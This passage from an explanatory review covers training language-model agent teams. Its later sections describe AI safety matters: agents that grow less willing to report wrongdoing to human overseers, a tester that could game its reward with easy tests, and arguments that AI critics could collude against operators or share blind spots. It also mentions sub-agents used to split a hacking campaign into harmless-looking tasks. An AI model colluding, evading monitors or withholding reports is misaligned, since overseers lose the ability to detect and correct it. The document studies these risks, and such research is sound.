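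$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i\mid a_{<i},x,s)\Big)$$

If the executor gives every correct step a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every step 0.25, it is 4. Training makes the planner prefer the plan with the lowest perplexity to the one with the highest. The executor then trains on the planner's plans, after a larger model has corrected its mistakes, and the cycle repeats.

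Agents trained this way outperformed independently trained pairs with all three base models that Zhu and colleagues tried, by an average of 1.3 to 4.4 points across groups of three benchmarks. With Llama-2-7B, the average on tasks outside the training set rose from 49.6 to 52.3. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because independently trained agents did not consistently improve on WebShop, a simulated online shop, when they trained for as many epochs as the others. The larger model's corrections also contributed. Without them, the average gain on WebShop and another web benchmark fell from 2.7 points to 1.7.

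On the same two benchmarks, training only the planner in this way kept 2.1 of the 2.7 points, while training only the executor kept almost none. This somewhat supports the Kimi team's decision to train the orchestrator, though the evidence comes from one small model and two benchmarks.

The planner and executor also never receive a common reward. The planner learns to favour plans that suit its current executor, while the executor learns to imitate correct tool calls. Zhu and colleagues argue that neither stage can lower the team's expected performance, but their proof treats lower perplexity as equivalent to higher reward. Lower perplexity may correlate with higher reward without guaranteeing it. Their experiments do show that agents can adapt to each other without a common training objective.

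### The same score with different coordination

Park and colleagues also trained teams in TeamGym, and in one experiment they compared training two agents one after the other with training them together. A coordinator questioned the other members of the team about a contract. The coordinator had its own policy, and the other members shared a second one. Both policies started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The language model GPT-5.5 rated the final decision, and this rating was the reward.

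| | Before training | One after the other | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the final decision (%) | about 12 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| Problems in which the coordinator questioned everyone (%) | 80.6 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Average words per question | 14.0 | 48.0 | 12.5 |
| Later questions that reused terms from the previous reply (%) | 3.2 | 42.9 | 13.5 |

Training the policies together nearly doubled the rating, from 11.97% to 22.38%, but training them in turn did about as well. The two methods differed more in how the resulting teams worked. After joint training, the coordinator sent every agent a short question. After separate stages, it wrote long questions, often based on the previous reply, and didn't always send them to the whole team. The reward did not directly depend on any of these behaviors.

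Park and colleagues interpret these results cautiously. They trained each team only once and measured the improvement on the same 36 problems they had used to choose the best version. On 26 problems about mergers, which were not part of training, the jointly trained team's rating rose only from 5.12% to 5.58%.

In another TeamGym experiment, the agents shared one policy, and each speaker chose who would speak next or ended the discussion by making the decision. Training raised the average rating on 39 validation problems about company filings from 21.85% to 41.08%. To find the source of the improvement, the researchers took discussions from before and after training and had both versions of the policy make the final decision for each. Using the discussions from after training raised the rating by about seven points, whichever version made the decision. Using the trained policy only for the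 final decision made almost no difference. So the agents had learned to hold more useful discussions, but hadn't become noticeably better at drawing conclusions from them.

### Shared or separate policies

With a shared policy, every agent can learn from the others' practice, but training for one role can interfere with another. Zhao and colleagues tested both arrangements with a method called AT-GRPO. At each turn, every agent produces several candidate responses to the same input, the method compares their rewards, and the best one continues the attempt. Agent $i$'s reward at turn $t$ is

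$$r_{t,i}=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{team}}+r_{t,i}^{\text{role}}$$

The researchers set $\alpha=1$, so the team reward and each agent's own role reward count equally. In a programming team, for example, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the final program passes. The coder's role reward is based on its own program. The tester's role reward is based on how often a correct reference program passes the tester's tests. The tester can earn this role reward by writing very easy tests, because a correct program will pass them. Only the team reward gives the tester a reason to write tests that help the coder find mistakes.

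Selected results for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters show how much the gains varied between tasks:

| | Single, untrained | Single, trained | Team, untrained | Team, shared policy | Team, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
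| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Some of the advantage over a single model existed before any joint training. On AIME 2024, a team of untrained agents scored twice as high as the single model. Training also did not improve the single model on either mathematics test, although it nearly doubled the accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' single model on different problems. The gap might be smaller with a stronger single-agent baseline.

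Whether separate or shared policies did better depended on the task. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, separate policies scored 24.0% on LiveCodeBench and a shared policy scored 20.9%, but on OlympiadBench the shared policy scored 39.6% and separate policies 35.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that writing code and writing tests require different skills, while both agents in the mathematics team have to reason about the problem and can benefit from the same training.

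Zeng and colleagues found another reason why a shared policy can learn more slowly. Their training program averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so a short verdict counts as much as a long solution. Each token in a short output therefore has more influence, and the noise in the tokens' gradients cancels out less. On mathematics problems, the role that decides on the final answer writes much less than the others, yet it accounted for a disproportionate share of the combined gradient. When the researchers corrected for length in one voting team with a shared policy, the team learned almost as fast as it did with separate policies and reached about the same peak.

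Separate policies can become unstable. The three voters shared one adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, and the program updated it three times at each training step. In the two larger models, the voters' outputs became more random during training, and accuracy fell after its peak. When the researchers merged the three updates into one for one team, its accuracy kept rising beyond the earlier peak and ended above that of the single trained model. Some differences between joint and separate training may therefore depend on details of the training program as well as on the agents' tasks.

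*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents no roles. Each is told only its position in a network of language models, and passes text to the next layer. Every agent has its own adapter, and all receive the same final reward. A network of three agents based on the smallest Qwen3 model scored 39.0% on a set of algebra questions, compared with 29.0% for a single trained model with the same number of trainable weights. The network also did better on five other tests. After training, the agents' behaviour varied with their positions.

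Lu and colleagues' network uses three model calls per question, while the single model uses one. On the algebra questions, the network also beat repeated sampling from the single model with the same number of calls. But the researchers didn't compare it with a network of agents trained apart, so the result supports training a network of several agents but doesn't show that training them together is better than training them apart. Larger networks sometimes did worse when trained from scratch. On a navigation test, they improved when the researchers trained a small network first and then added agents to it.

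### What the scores say about goals

Most of these studies measure whether a team reaches the right answer. A better score can mean that the agents pursue that answer more reliably, or that they have learned skills or habits that lead to it under the test's conditions.

When Zhao and colleagues swapped the roles of their two trained Plan-Path policies, the success rate fell from 96% to 6%. This shows that the agents had learned different jobs, but they may still have shared a goal, because an agent can have the goal of finding the right route without being able to do its partner's work.

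The jointly trained coordinator in TeamGym questioned every member on all 26 merger problems, although the team's decisions were hardly better than before training. It may have learned to consult everyone as a habit, or it may have been looking for the relevant facts but lacked the skill to use them. One could distinguish these explanations by giving it a team in which some members' descriptions say they have nothing useful to contribute. A coordinator that was looking for relevant facts should learn not to question those members, at least if it could recognise them from their descriptions.

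Consulting every member can make a team's decisions worse. In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave tax problems to models they had not trained. Some members had documents but none of the decisive facts. The success rate was 21.2% when the final decision was based on everyone's messages, and 68.9% when those members' messages were removed. A habit that earned reward in one team could therefore make another team worse, even if all its members had trained on a common reward.

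### What developers have disclosed

In August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI forecast that developers would train AI agents to work together. The Kimi team's work partly fits this forecast, since it trained an orchestrator but kept the sub-agents frozen. The Ant Group team trained both kinds of agent in a research system. It is unclear from the public documents on Codex and Claude Code whether their agents were trained to coordinate, so how they divide work could come from joint training, instructions, or what each model learned on its own.

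## Do agents trained on a team reward still act as one when their interests differ?

When every agent in a team receives the same reward, an agent that pursues the team's success behaves just like one that pursues its own payoff, because the two are equal. The difference can show only when the agents' interests differ. To find out whether a team-trained system would still act as a team, a developer therefore has to create such a situation and have a way to interpret the result.

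### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

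Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$$

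and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns about the change will start choosing left. This shows that it was choosing right because of what followed from it.

The same method distinguishes goals from means. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered to it only as a way of getting the cheese.

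By this definition, a trained policy is usually not an agent on its own, because its weights are frozen and it behaves the same way even when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Language models are a partial exception, because they may act differently, with the same weights, when an experimenter describes new rules in the prompt.

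One training set-up can contain more than one agent in this sense. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor that picks a single action $A$ on the advice of a critic, which gives every possible action a score $Q$. The action leads to a reward $R$. The two parts maximise different quantities:

$$\text{actor: } Q(A)\qquad\qquad\text{critic: } -\big(R-Q(A)\big)^2$$

Suppose the critic scores two actions at 3 and 1, so the actor takes the first. Then the second action becomes worth 5. If the experimenter holds the critic's scores fixed, the actor still takes the first action, because it responds only to the scores. If the critic is free to learn, it raises the second score to 5, and the actor switches. The method therefore identifies the actor and critic as two agents with different goals. In a coarser description that leaves out the scores, the same system is a single agent that acts to obtain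 reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. They warn against treating the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism, because the system then appears not to be trying to influence the reward.

In their method, decisions that respond to the same final payoff belong to the same agent, so a searcher and a checker whose behaviour depends only on the score of their joint report would count as one. But this depends on how the experimenter writes down the payoff. If the two agents' payoffs are written as a single number, the experimenter cannot change the searcher's without changing the checker's. Giving each agent its own payoff lets the experimenter change them separately and observe which agent responds to which.

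### Changing the payoffs instead of the partners

In a private-payoff test, agents that have already trained on a team reward play a game where each has its own payoff. The test measures whose payoffs their choices serve.

Suppose an agent can either keep 4 points or give its partner 10. An agent that pursues the team's total will give, and one that pursues its own payoff will keep. Giving once is weak evidence that the agent pursues the total, because it might give out of habit. The experimenter therefore lowers the partner's gain from 10 to 2. An agent that pursues the total now keeps its points, while one that gives out of habit still gives. If an agent switches when the partner's gain is about 8, it values the partner's points half as much as its own, which corresponds to a reward mixing weight of one third.

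Earlier tests gave trained agents new partners but kept the payoffs the same. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios, years before the current work on language-model teams. In the procedure described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a developer trains a population of agents in a game world, and the test then places them in the same world with agents they have never met, usually alongside some familiar ones. Because the agents already know the world, the test isolates how well they cope with strangers.

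As with the Hanabi agents, an agent may do poorly with unfamiliar partners only because they share no conventions. Giving each agent a private payoff provides more direct evidence of what it pursues, but also puts it in a game it has never practised.

### One reward for up to nine agents

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, ran games of this kind on Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model they had trained for teamwork at the company General Reasoning. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. It works as an organisation in which a lead agent, called the CEO, reads the task and hires up to eight specialists, such as a "Data Engineer". The agents share files and a message board, and each can read any other agent's full working record. They all run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far.

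The return from one attempt is the sum of all the rewards that its $N$ agents collected:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{t} r_{k,t}$$

As in GRPO, the training program compares this return with those of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16. It applies the resulting advantage to every token the agents wrote, regardless of how much each agent contributed. Smaller reward terms penalise failed tool calls and penalise the CEO for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allows.

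A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel, because an organisation that finishes more before the limit earns more. Training ran for 200 steps and covered 147 kinds of task, and the limit rose from two hours to just over five during that time. The CEO worked alone in about a fifth of the attempts, but the other attempts supplied about 90% of the training tokens.

Unlike the Kimi team, Zarov and colleagues froze none of the agents. Their results show that training every agent can succeed without assigning credit to each one, at least with large batches of attempts. The average score across 16 benchmarks and four team sizes rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. The trained model also did better as an organisation with up to eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs,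 the organisation scored 39.0% and the single agent 23.8%.

Most of that advantage came from writing more. On the benchmarks where the organisation did better, a single agent made to produce as many tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. When another copy of the model chose the best of eight separate attempts, the result was within a point of the organisation's score on average. The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent that wrote as much. Two other models lost points on average when they worked as organisations, perhaps because they had never been trained with the tools.

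The organisations also changed how they divided their work. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of opening plans in these tasks that gave each specialist its own component fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end, while the share with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22% to 49%. The share of organisations in which at least one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

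The specialists' written reasoning also changed. At the start of training, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of the attempts with two or more specialists, and near the end this rose to almost 60%. In one late attempt at a sports-betting task, a specialist looked in the shared files for a model that a teammate was building, did not find it, and wrote to offer help.

One would expect this from agents that care about their team's success. But in training, helping a teammate could raise an agent's own reward as much as doing its own work, so an agent would have acted the same way whether it helped out of habit, out of concern for the team or to raise its own reward.

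### What the agents did with their own payoffs

Zarov and colleagues then took copies of the model saved at ten points between steps 50 and 200 and tested them on games that were not part of training. Most of these games gave the agents individual payoffs.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its endowment to put into a common pool. If eight players share the pool equally and every token in it becomes two, a player that contributes one token gets back a quarter of a token, but the group gains one. In the stag hunt, at least six of eight players had to choose the stag to succeed, while a player that chose the hare was sure of 4 tokens. In the intergroup game, eight agents in two teams could keep their tokens, spend them on their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited everyone.

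| | Step 50 | In between | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of endowment contributed | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 50–53% |
| Public goods with punishment: share contributed | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag hunt: share choosing the stag | 98% | falling | 56% |
| Intergroup: tokens spent against the other team | 56% | about 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |

Public goods contributions were about the same at step 200 as at step 50, and the fall to 31% followed an unusually cooperative checkpoint, so the results do not show a steady loss of cooperation.

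The final round shows more about the agents' goals than the average does, because contributing then cannot bring a later return. An agent that pursued the group's total would still contribute. The share of runs in which nobody contributed in the final round rose from 23% at step 100 to 71% from step 150 onwards, although every version of the model began the game generously. The later agents therefore seem to have contributed mainly while others might respond. Their high contributions in the game with punishment are consistent with this, since punishment can make contributing the better choice even for a selfish player.

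People often behave similarly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that cooperation in human public goods experiments tends to start fairly high and decline over repeated rounds, and cites costly punishment as one way to sustain it.

In the stag hunt, the group coordinated in an average of 1.47 out of three rounds, down from 2.97. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to nearly 100%. Openly self-interested language did not increase. It appeared in the reasoning of 30% of agents at step 50 and 18–25% at the end. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the agents had become more cautious about depending on others, not simply more selfish.

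A calculation shows how hard it is to separate caution from selfishness here. Suppose each hunter gets $S$ tokens if at least six hunt and nothing otherwise, and an agent expects each of the seven others to hunt with probability 0.56. At least five of them will then hunt about 34% of the time, and exactly five about 22% of the time. If the agent counts only its own tokens, it should hunt if

$$0.34\,S>4$$

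so the stag must be worth about 12 tokens. If it counts everyone's tokens, it must add the gain to the five others whose hunt succeeds only because it joined:

$$0.34\,S+0.22\times5S>4$$

This holds when $S$ is above 3. In a stag hunt, the stag is always worth more than the hare, which was worth 4, so an agent with these expectations would hunt the stag if it pursued the group's total.

One agent that Zarov and colleagues quote chose the hare because it "guarantees 4 more tokens, bringing me to 8". It counted only its own tokens, although its language was not openly selfish, so a lack of selfish language is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the group's payoff. But this agent also had reason to expect less help from the others than in the calculation. Only four players had hunted in the first round, and if the same four hunted again, it would have been only the fifth hunter. The hare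 would then have been the better choice for the group as well.

In the intergroup game, the agents spent less against the other team, but most of the freed tokens went to themselves and their own teams. The share they kept for themselves rose from 20% to 47–58%, while the pool for all eight agents never received more than 1%. Although all eight ran on the same weights, they did not treat themselves as one team. They may have learned to work for whichever group their instructions describe as theirs.

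Two other tests gave more cooperative results. In a shared fishery, the agents asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable catch at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed. Overfishing would have reduced everyone's later catches, so restraint could also have served each agent's own interest. In a simulated emergency, two of eight crew members had to give up their places so that the air would last for the others. Through step 190, enough agents did so in all 270 runs. This second result is the best evidence that the agents would sometimes put the group's outcome above their own.

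At step 200, however, the crew failed in 2 of 30 runs. The agents drew lots, but most of those chosen declined to go, and nobody else volunteered. One agent had offered to go if the group thought it should, but the others deferred too. These agents may have wanted the same thing but lacked a way to decide who would act.

### Refusing and reporting

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents would stay within limits set by humans. In three separate scenarios, the agents could take control from a human committee, sign a falsified safety report, or join a cyberattack at other agents' urging. No agent took control or joined the attack in any run, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of those asked to sign the report refused.

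The agents became less likely to tell humans about the problem. In the scenario about taking control, every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards at most 7% of runs included any appeal to humans. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to almost zero and stayed there. In the falsified document scenario, the share of agents reporting it to the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, returned to 68% by step 190 and was 53% at step 200.

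In the cyberattack scenario, the agents' reasoning still mentioned reporting in at least 97% of runs until step 180 and in 70% at step 200. Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They suggest that it developed because training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. They also cite Agrawal and colleagues' *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), which found related declines among single agents when tasks were more complex or offered more alternatives to reporting. Even without a team reward, therefore, agents can become less willing to report.

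Each agent in these organisations could still refuse to take part in something harmful. But by the end of training, people overseeing nine agents could rarely count on even one of them to raise the alarm in two of the three scenarios.

### Did the team reward cause these changes?

The study can't show that the team reward caused the changes, because Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, which they say they could not afford to do. Any long period of reinforcement learning on these tasks might have had the same effects. The earliest version they tested in the games came from step 50, so they also have no measurement from before reinforcement learning.

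The study covers only one training run. Its statistical tests compare games played by different versions of one model, so they cannot show whether a second run would also have become so much less cooperative around step 150. Public goods contributions changed more between neighbouring checkpoints than over the whole period, so any single low or high point calls for caution.

Longer reasoning is another possible cause. In the stag hunt, each agent's reasoning grew from about 700 words early on to about 1,100 later. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting GPT-4o to reason in five or six steps reduced its cooperation by about 60% in a single-round public goods game. Asking it to reflect had a similar effect, and neither change involved new training. *Corrupted by Reasoning* likewise finds that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods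 games. This explanation fits the stag hunt better than Avalon's public goods results, where contributions partly recovered late in training.

Part of the training may also have encouraged caution directly. For tasks in which the organisation traded or placed bets over a long period, Zarov and colleagues used a different advantage. If attempt $i$ ends with $X_i$ times its starting money, the advantage is

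$$A_i=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{X_i^{\beta}}{\text{average of }X^{\beta}\text{ in the group}}-1\right]$$

With $\beta=1$, training favours whatever makes the most money on average. The researchers set $\beta$ to about 0.26 to make the agents more averse to risk. Suppose a bet is equally likely to double the organisation's money or lose 70% of it. The bet raises average wealth by 15%, but the average of $X^\beta$ is 0.96, compared with 1 for not betting, so training would teach the organisation to refuse it. An agent that learned caution from such tasks might also prefer a guaranteed hare. Zarov and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and only some of the training tasks used this objective, but a comparison run without that objective could test it.

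Even a perfect comparison would not remove the ambiguity that underlies goal misgeneralisation. In training, "raise the organisation's result" and "raise the score my instructions call mine" would have earned exactly the same reward. The private payoffs separate these goals, but they also give the agent an unfamiliar role. A model told that it is a player with its own tokens may act like the players in the texts it learned from, yet still work for the group in a real organisation.

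Piche and colleagues trained agents on summed payoffs in Trust-and-Split. These agents' cooperation depended much less on how their partners behaved, and they cooperated even with greedy ones. They also cooperated successfully with the agents that had learned to cooperate selectively. Piche and colleagues trained each kind of agent with eight random seeds, so this result doesn't rest on a single run. But the agents played the same game in training and in the test, so their generosity might have been a habit suited to that game, while Avalon's agents had to work out how to behave under new rules.

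*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) shows why a good group result isn't enough to infer what agents are pursuing. The study optimised models for one player's own payoff in some games and for the group's welfare in others. In two games about shared resources, a Qwen model never achieved the group's goal until it was optimised for the group's welfare, after which it succeeded at a high rate. But in Minimum Effort, a coordination game, one version optimised only for its own payoff also found the outcome that was best for everyone. In other cases, optimising for welfare made the models cooperate in the intended way more often without a matching rise in success or welfare.

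Zarov and colleagues plan to release Avalon-M1-Mini's weights, so other researchers could extend the games, for example by varying how much a contribution benefits the other players while keeping its value to the contributor the same. An agent that pursued only its own payoff would have no reason to contribute more in the final round when the others stood to gain more. If the final-round contributions of Avalon's agents rose steadily with the benefit to others, this would be good evidence that they give weight to each other's payoffs.

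## Does training agents separately keep their goals separate?

Avalon-M1's agents trained as one organisation and became less willing to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Developers could instead train AI systems separately, give them different jobs and have them check each other's work. This is a safeguard only if separate training gives the systems separate goals, or at least makes it hard for them to collude (secretly cooperate against the people who use them).

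### Services instead of a single agent

The engineer Eric Drexler has developed the idea in most detail. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he objects that studies of highly capable AI usually treat it as the mind of one rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. Developing new services is one of those jobs, so the collection can have general abilities without containing a general agent.

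Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, describes how such systems could carry out a large project:

1. People give a goal to several generative models, which propose different plans.
2. Other models compare and criticise the plans, and people use the results to choose one.
3. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget.
4. Independent monitors evaluate the results, and people revise the plan.

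Suppose a model planning a factory secretly favours a poor site. Other agents buy the land and order the materials, so the model has to name the site in a written plan that they can read. Critics can read the plan too. A single agent that did everything could keep its reasons, and much of its plan, to itself.

Drexler's open agency framework separates roles, but he allows that one large AI model could fill all of them. A developer could therefore build an open agency from copies of one model without training anything separately. However, Drexler's argument about collusion requires more variety among the systems than copies of one model would provide.

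### Why varied systems need not collude

Many researchers have dismissed plans of this kind because they expect highly capable systems to collude. Drexler's 2019 report replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Small | Collusion fails |
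| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | A few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Missing or uneven |

He argues that developers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway: competing proposals improve answers, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats each question afresh gives stable results. A later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested AI.

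A small calculation suggests an answer. Suppose one system gives a deceptive answer, and each of $n$ critics independently reports it with probability $r$. The deception succeeds with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

With ten critics and $r=0.3$, the deception succeeds 2.8% of the time. If the deceiver gains $G$ when it succeeds and loses $L$ when a critic reports it, it comes out ahead on average only if $G$ is more than about 34 times $L$. The critics don't have to be very reliable for this to work, as long as they are independent. If they are ten copies that always respond alike, they count as one critic, and the deception succeeds 70% of the time. Drexler accepts that a designer must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information.

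Critics point out that copies might collude, that models on the internet are hard to isolate, and that language models learn from much of the same text. Drexler replies that examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him, because he claims only that some arrangements resist collusion. This is correct, but a developer also needs a way to tell which arrangements will work.

### Could capable systems coordinate anyway?

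Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejects the approach in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He claims that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and could then probably behave as a single agent, even if people had set them against each other. The argument has four main premises:

- The systems have goals that concern the outside world.
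- Their goals are not exact opposites, so all of them can gain by cooperating.
- Each can predict whether the others would cooperate, and can make its own cooperation depend on that.
- People cannot predict the systems this well, so they cannot join the arrangement.

None of these premises requires the systems to have a common goal, to train together or even to exchange messages.

The second premise holds more often than it might seem. Suppose two systems want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Each values getting the resources at 1, and values either the other's success or being switched off at 0. If they cooperate against their operators and toss a coin for the resources, each has an expected value of 0.5. If either exposes the plan and the operators switch both off, each gets 0. So both gain by cooperating even though their goals conflict. If each instead valued the other's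 success at −1, the coin toss would be worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0, no better than being switched off.

A developer would have to make the goals directly opposed to remove the incentive completely. Rewarding a critic for exposing a planner's mistakes is easy, but the reward determines the critic's training objective, not the goal it learns. In the calculation with ten critics, Yudkowsky's argument implies that $r$ could fall from 0.3 to zero for all of them at once if they all expect to gain by keeping quiet.

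Drexler disputes the first premise, arguing that a language model trained on prediction can imitate an agent without being one, so it need not have goals about the world. This argument is weaker for current models that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks.

Drexler also disputes the third premise. A system that receives one question and has no memory of earlier ones may not know which other systems will check its answer. If it could infer that similar systems exist, it should also be able to infer that there are different ones whose job is to expose deception. Yudkowsky grants that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thinks they could, by helping people design and test defences.

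Others question why the coalition would exclude people. If some systems partly shared human aims, they would have a reason to side with people, and being able to verify each other's goals would help them find allies. But this reply works only if developers have already partly succeeded in aligning those systems.

Each argument may be partly right. A large group with limited channels might resist collusion, but two highly capable systems debating without such limits might still collude. The Hanabi experiments showed that agents trained apart often fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, but those agents relied mostly on learned habits. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that could work out what an unfamiliar partner would do.

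### Can the whole become an agent?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has considered a collective of general agents that train on different objectives and learn to solve harder tasks together. People could limit the collective's abilities by removing members or restricting communication, without retraining the agents. But once the agents have learned to work together, people can no longer infer from their different training objectives that they will act separately.

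A related argument came up in discussion of a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on controlling the motivations of AI systems. According to this argument, an open agency might be dangerous even if each of its components is safe, just as a neural network might scheme even though a single weight is only a number and can't. Checking each message between the components might not reveal the problem, because a harmful plan could consist of many small steps that each look valid. On this view, developers shouldn't train such a system end to end, because doing so could encourage agency in the whole system even if each component stayed safe.

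Peshkin and colleagues' theorem about joint updates gives some support to this worry, since training on a common reward can favour a combination of habits that no component would have learned alone. But the combination won't necessarily be a capable agent, as the teams with lazy members showed.

Avoiding end-to-end training also does not guarantee that safe-looking parts form a safe whole. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to divide its work into harmless-looking tasks and then gave them to separate sub-agents. People supplied the harmful goal in that case, but Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can be impossible to correct as a group.

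### What a developer gives up by training parts separately

Separation will protect people only if developers keep using it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that they won't. It argues that agents will be more intelligent and better at acting than systems that only give answers, so anyone who uses only those systems will lose to competitors who use agents.

A comment on *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* makes the more limited point that components adapted to one another should work better than an arbitrary combination, though it is hard to say by how much. This is because an advanced system plans how to learn more about its situation, so its knowledge, goals and ability to act depend on each other. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes how exchanging control information between parts through a narrow symbolic interface restricts what a system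 can do, and how small changes to the interface can disrupt it. The alternative is an integrated agent that closely connects perception, memory and action.

Drexler agrees that a single agent may be best for tasks such as driving, which require fast decisions. But he argues that large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, take many skills over a long period. He expects that merging their planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have major drawbacks and bring no real gain in simplicity.

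The experiments with language-model teams suggest that the answer depends on the task, since joint training helped far more in Plan-Path than in Zeng and colleagues' voting teams. A developer loses little by training agents separately if they rarely need to respond to each other. If they often do, the developer could train the planners and workers together but leave the critics out. This would preserve much of the benefit of joint training without teaching the critics to help the team they are supposed to check.

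### How different are separately trained models?

Keeping the critics out of a team's training helps less if they still make the same mistakes as its members. Developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

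$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that two models choose the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated. The adjustment is necessary because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa$ is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 would mean that they agreed no more often than expected from their accuracies.

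Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so an evaluator might be too lenient towards a model with the same blind spots.

A later study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when their developers and architectures differed.

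Correlation of this kind could greatly weaken a group of critics. Suppose that in 20% of cases all ten critics have the same blind spot and act as one, while in the other 80% they remain independent. The chance that a deception succeeds is then

$$0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.028=0.16$$

This is almost six times the chance with fully independent critics, and adding more critics with the same blind spot could not reduce it below 0.14.

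However, models can make similar mistakes without having similar goals, just as two students can choose the same wrong answer in an exam and want different things. These studies show that separately trained models may overlook the same problem, which weakens oversight even if they don't collude. They provide much less evidence about whether the models would deliberately protect each other.

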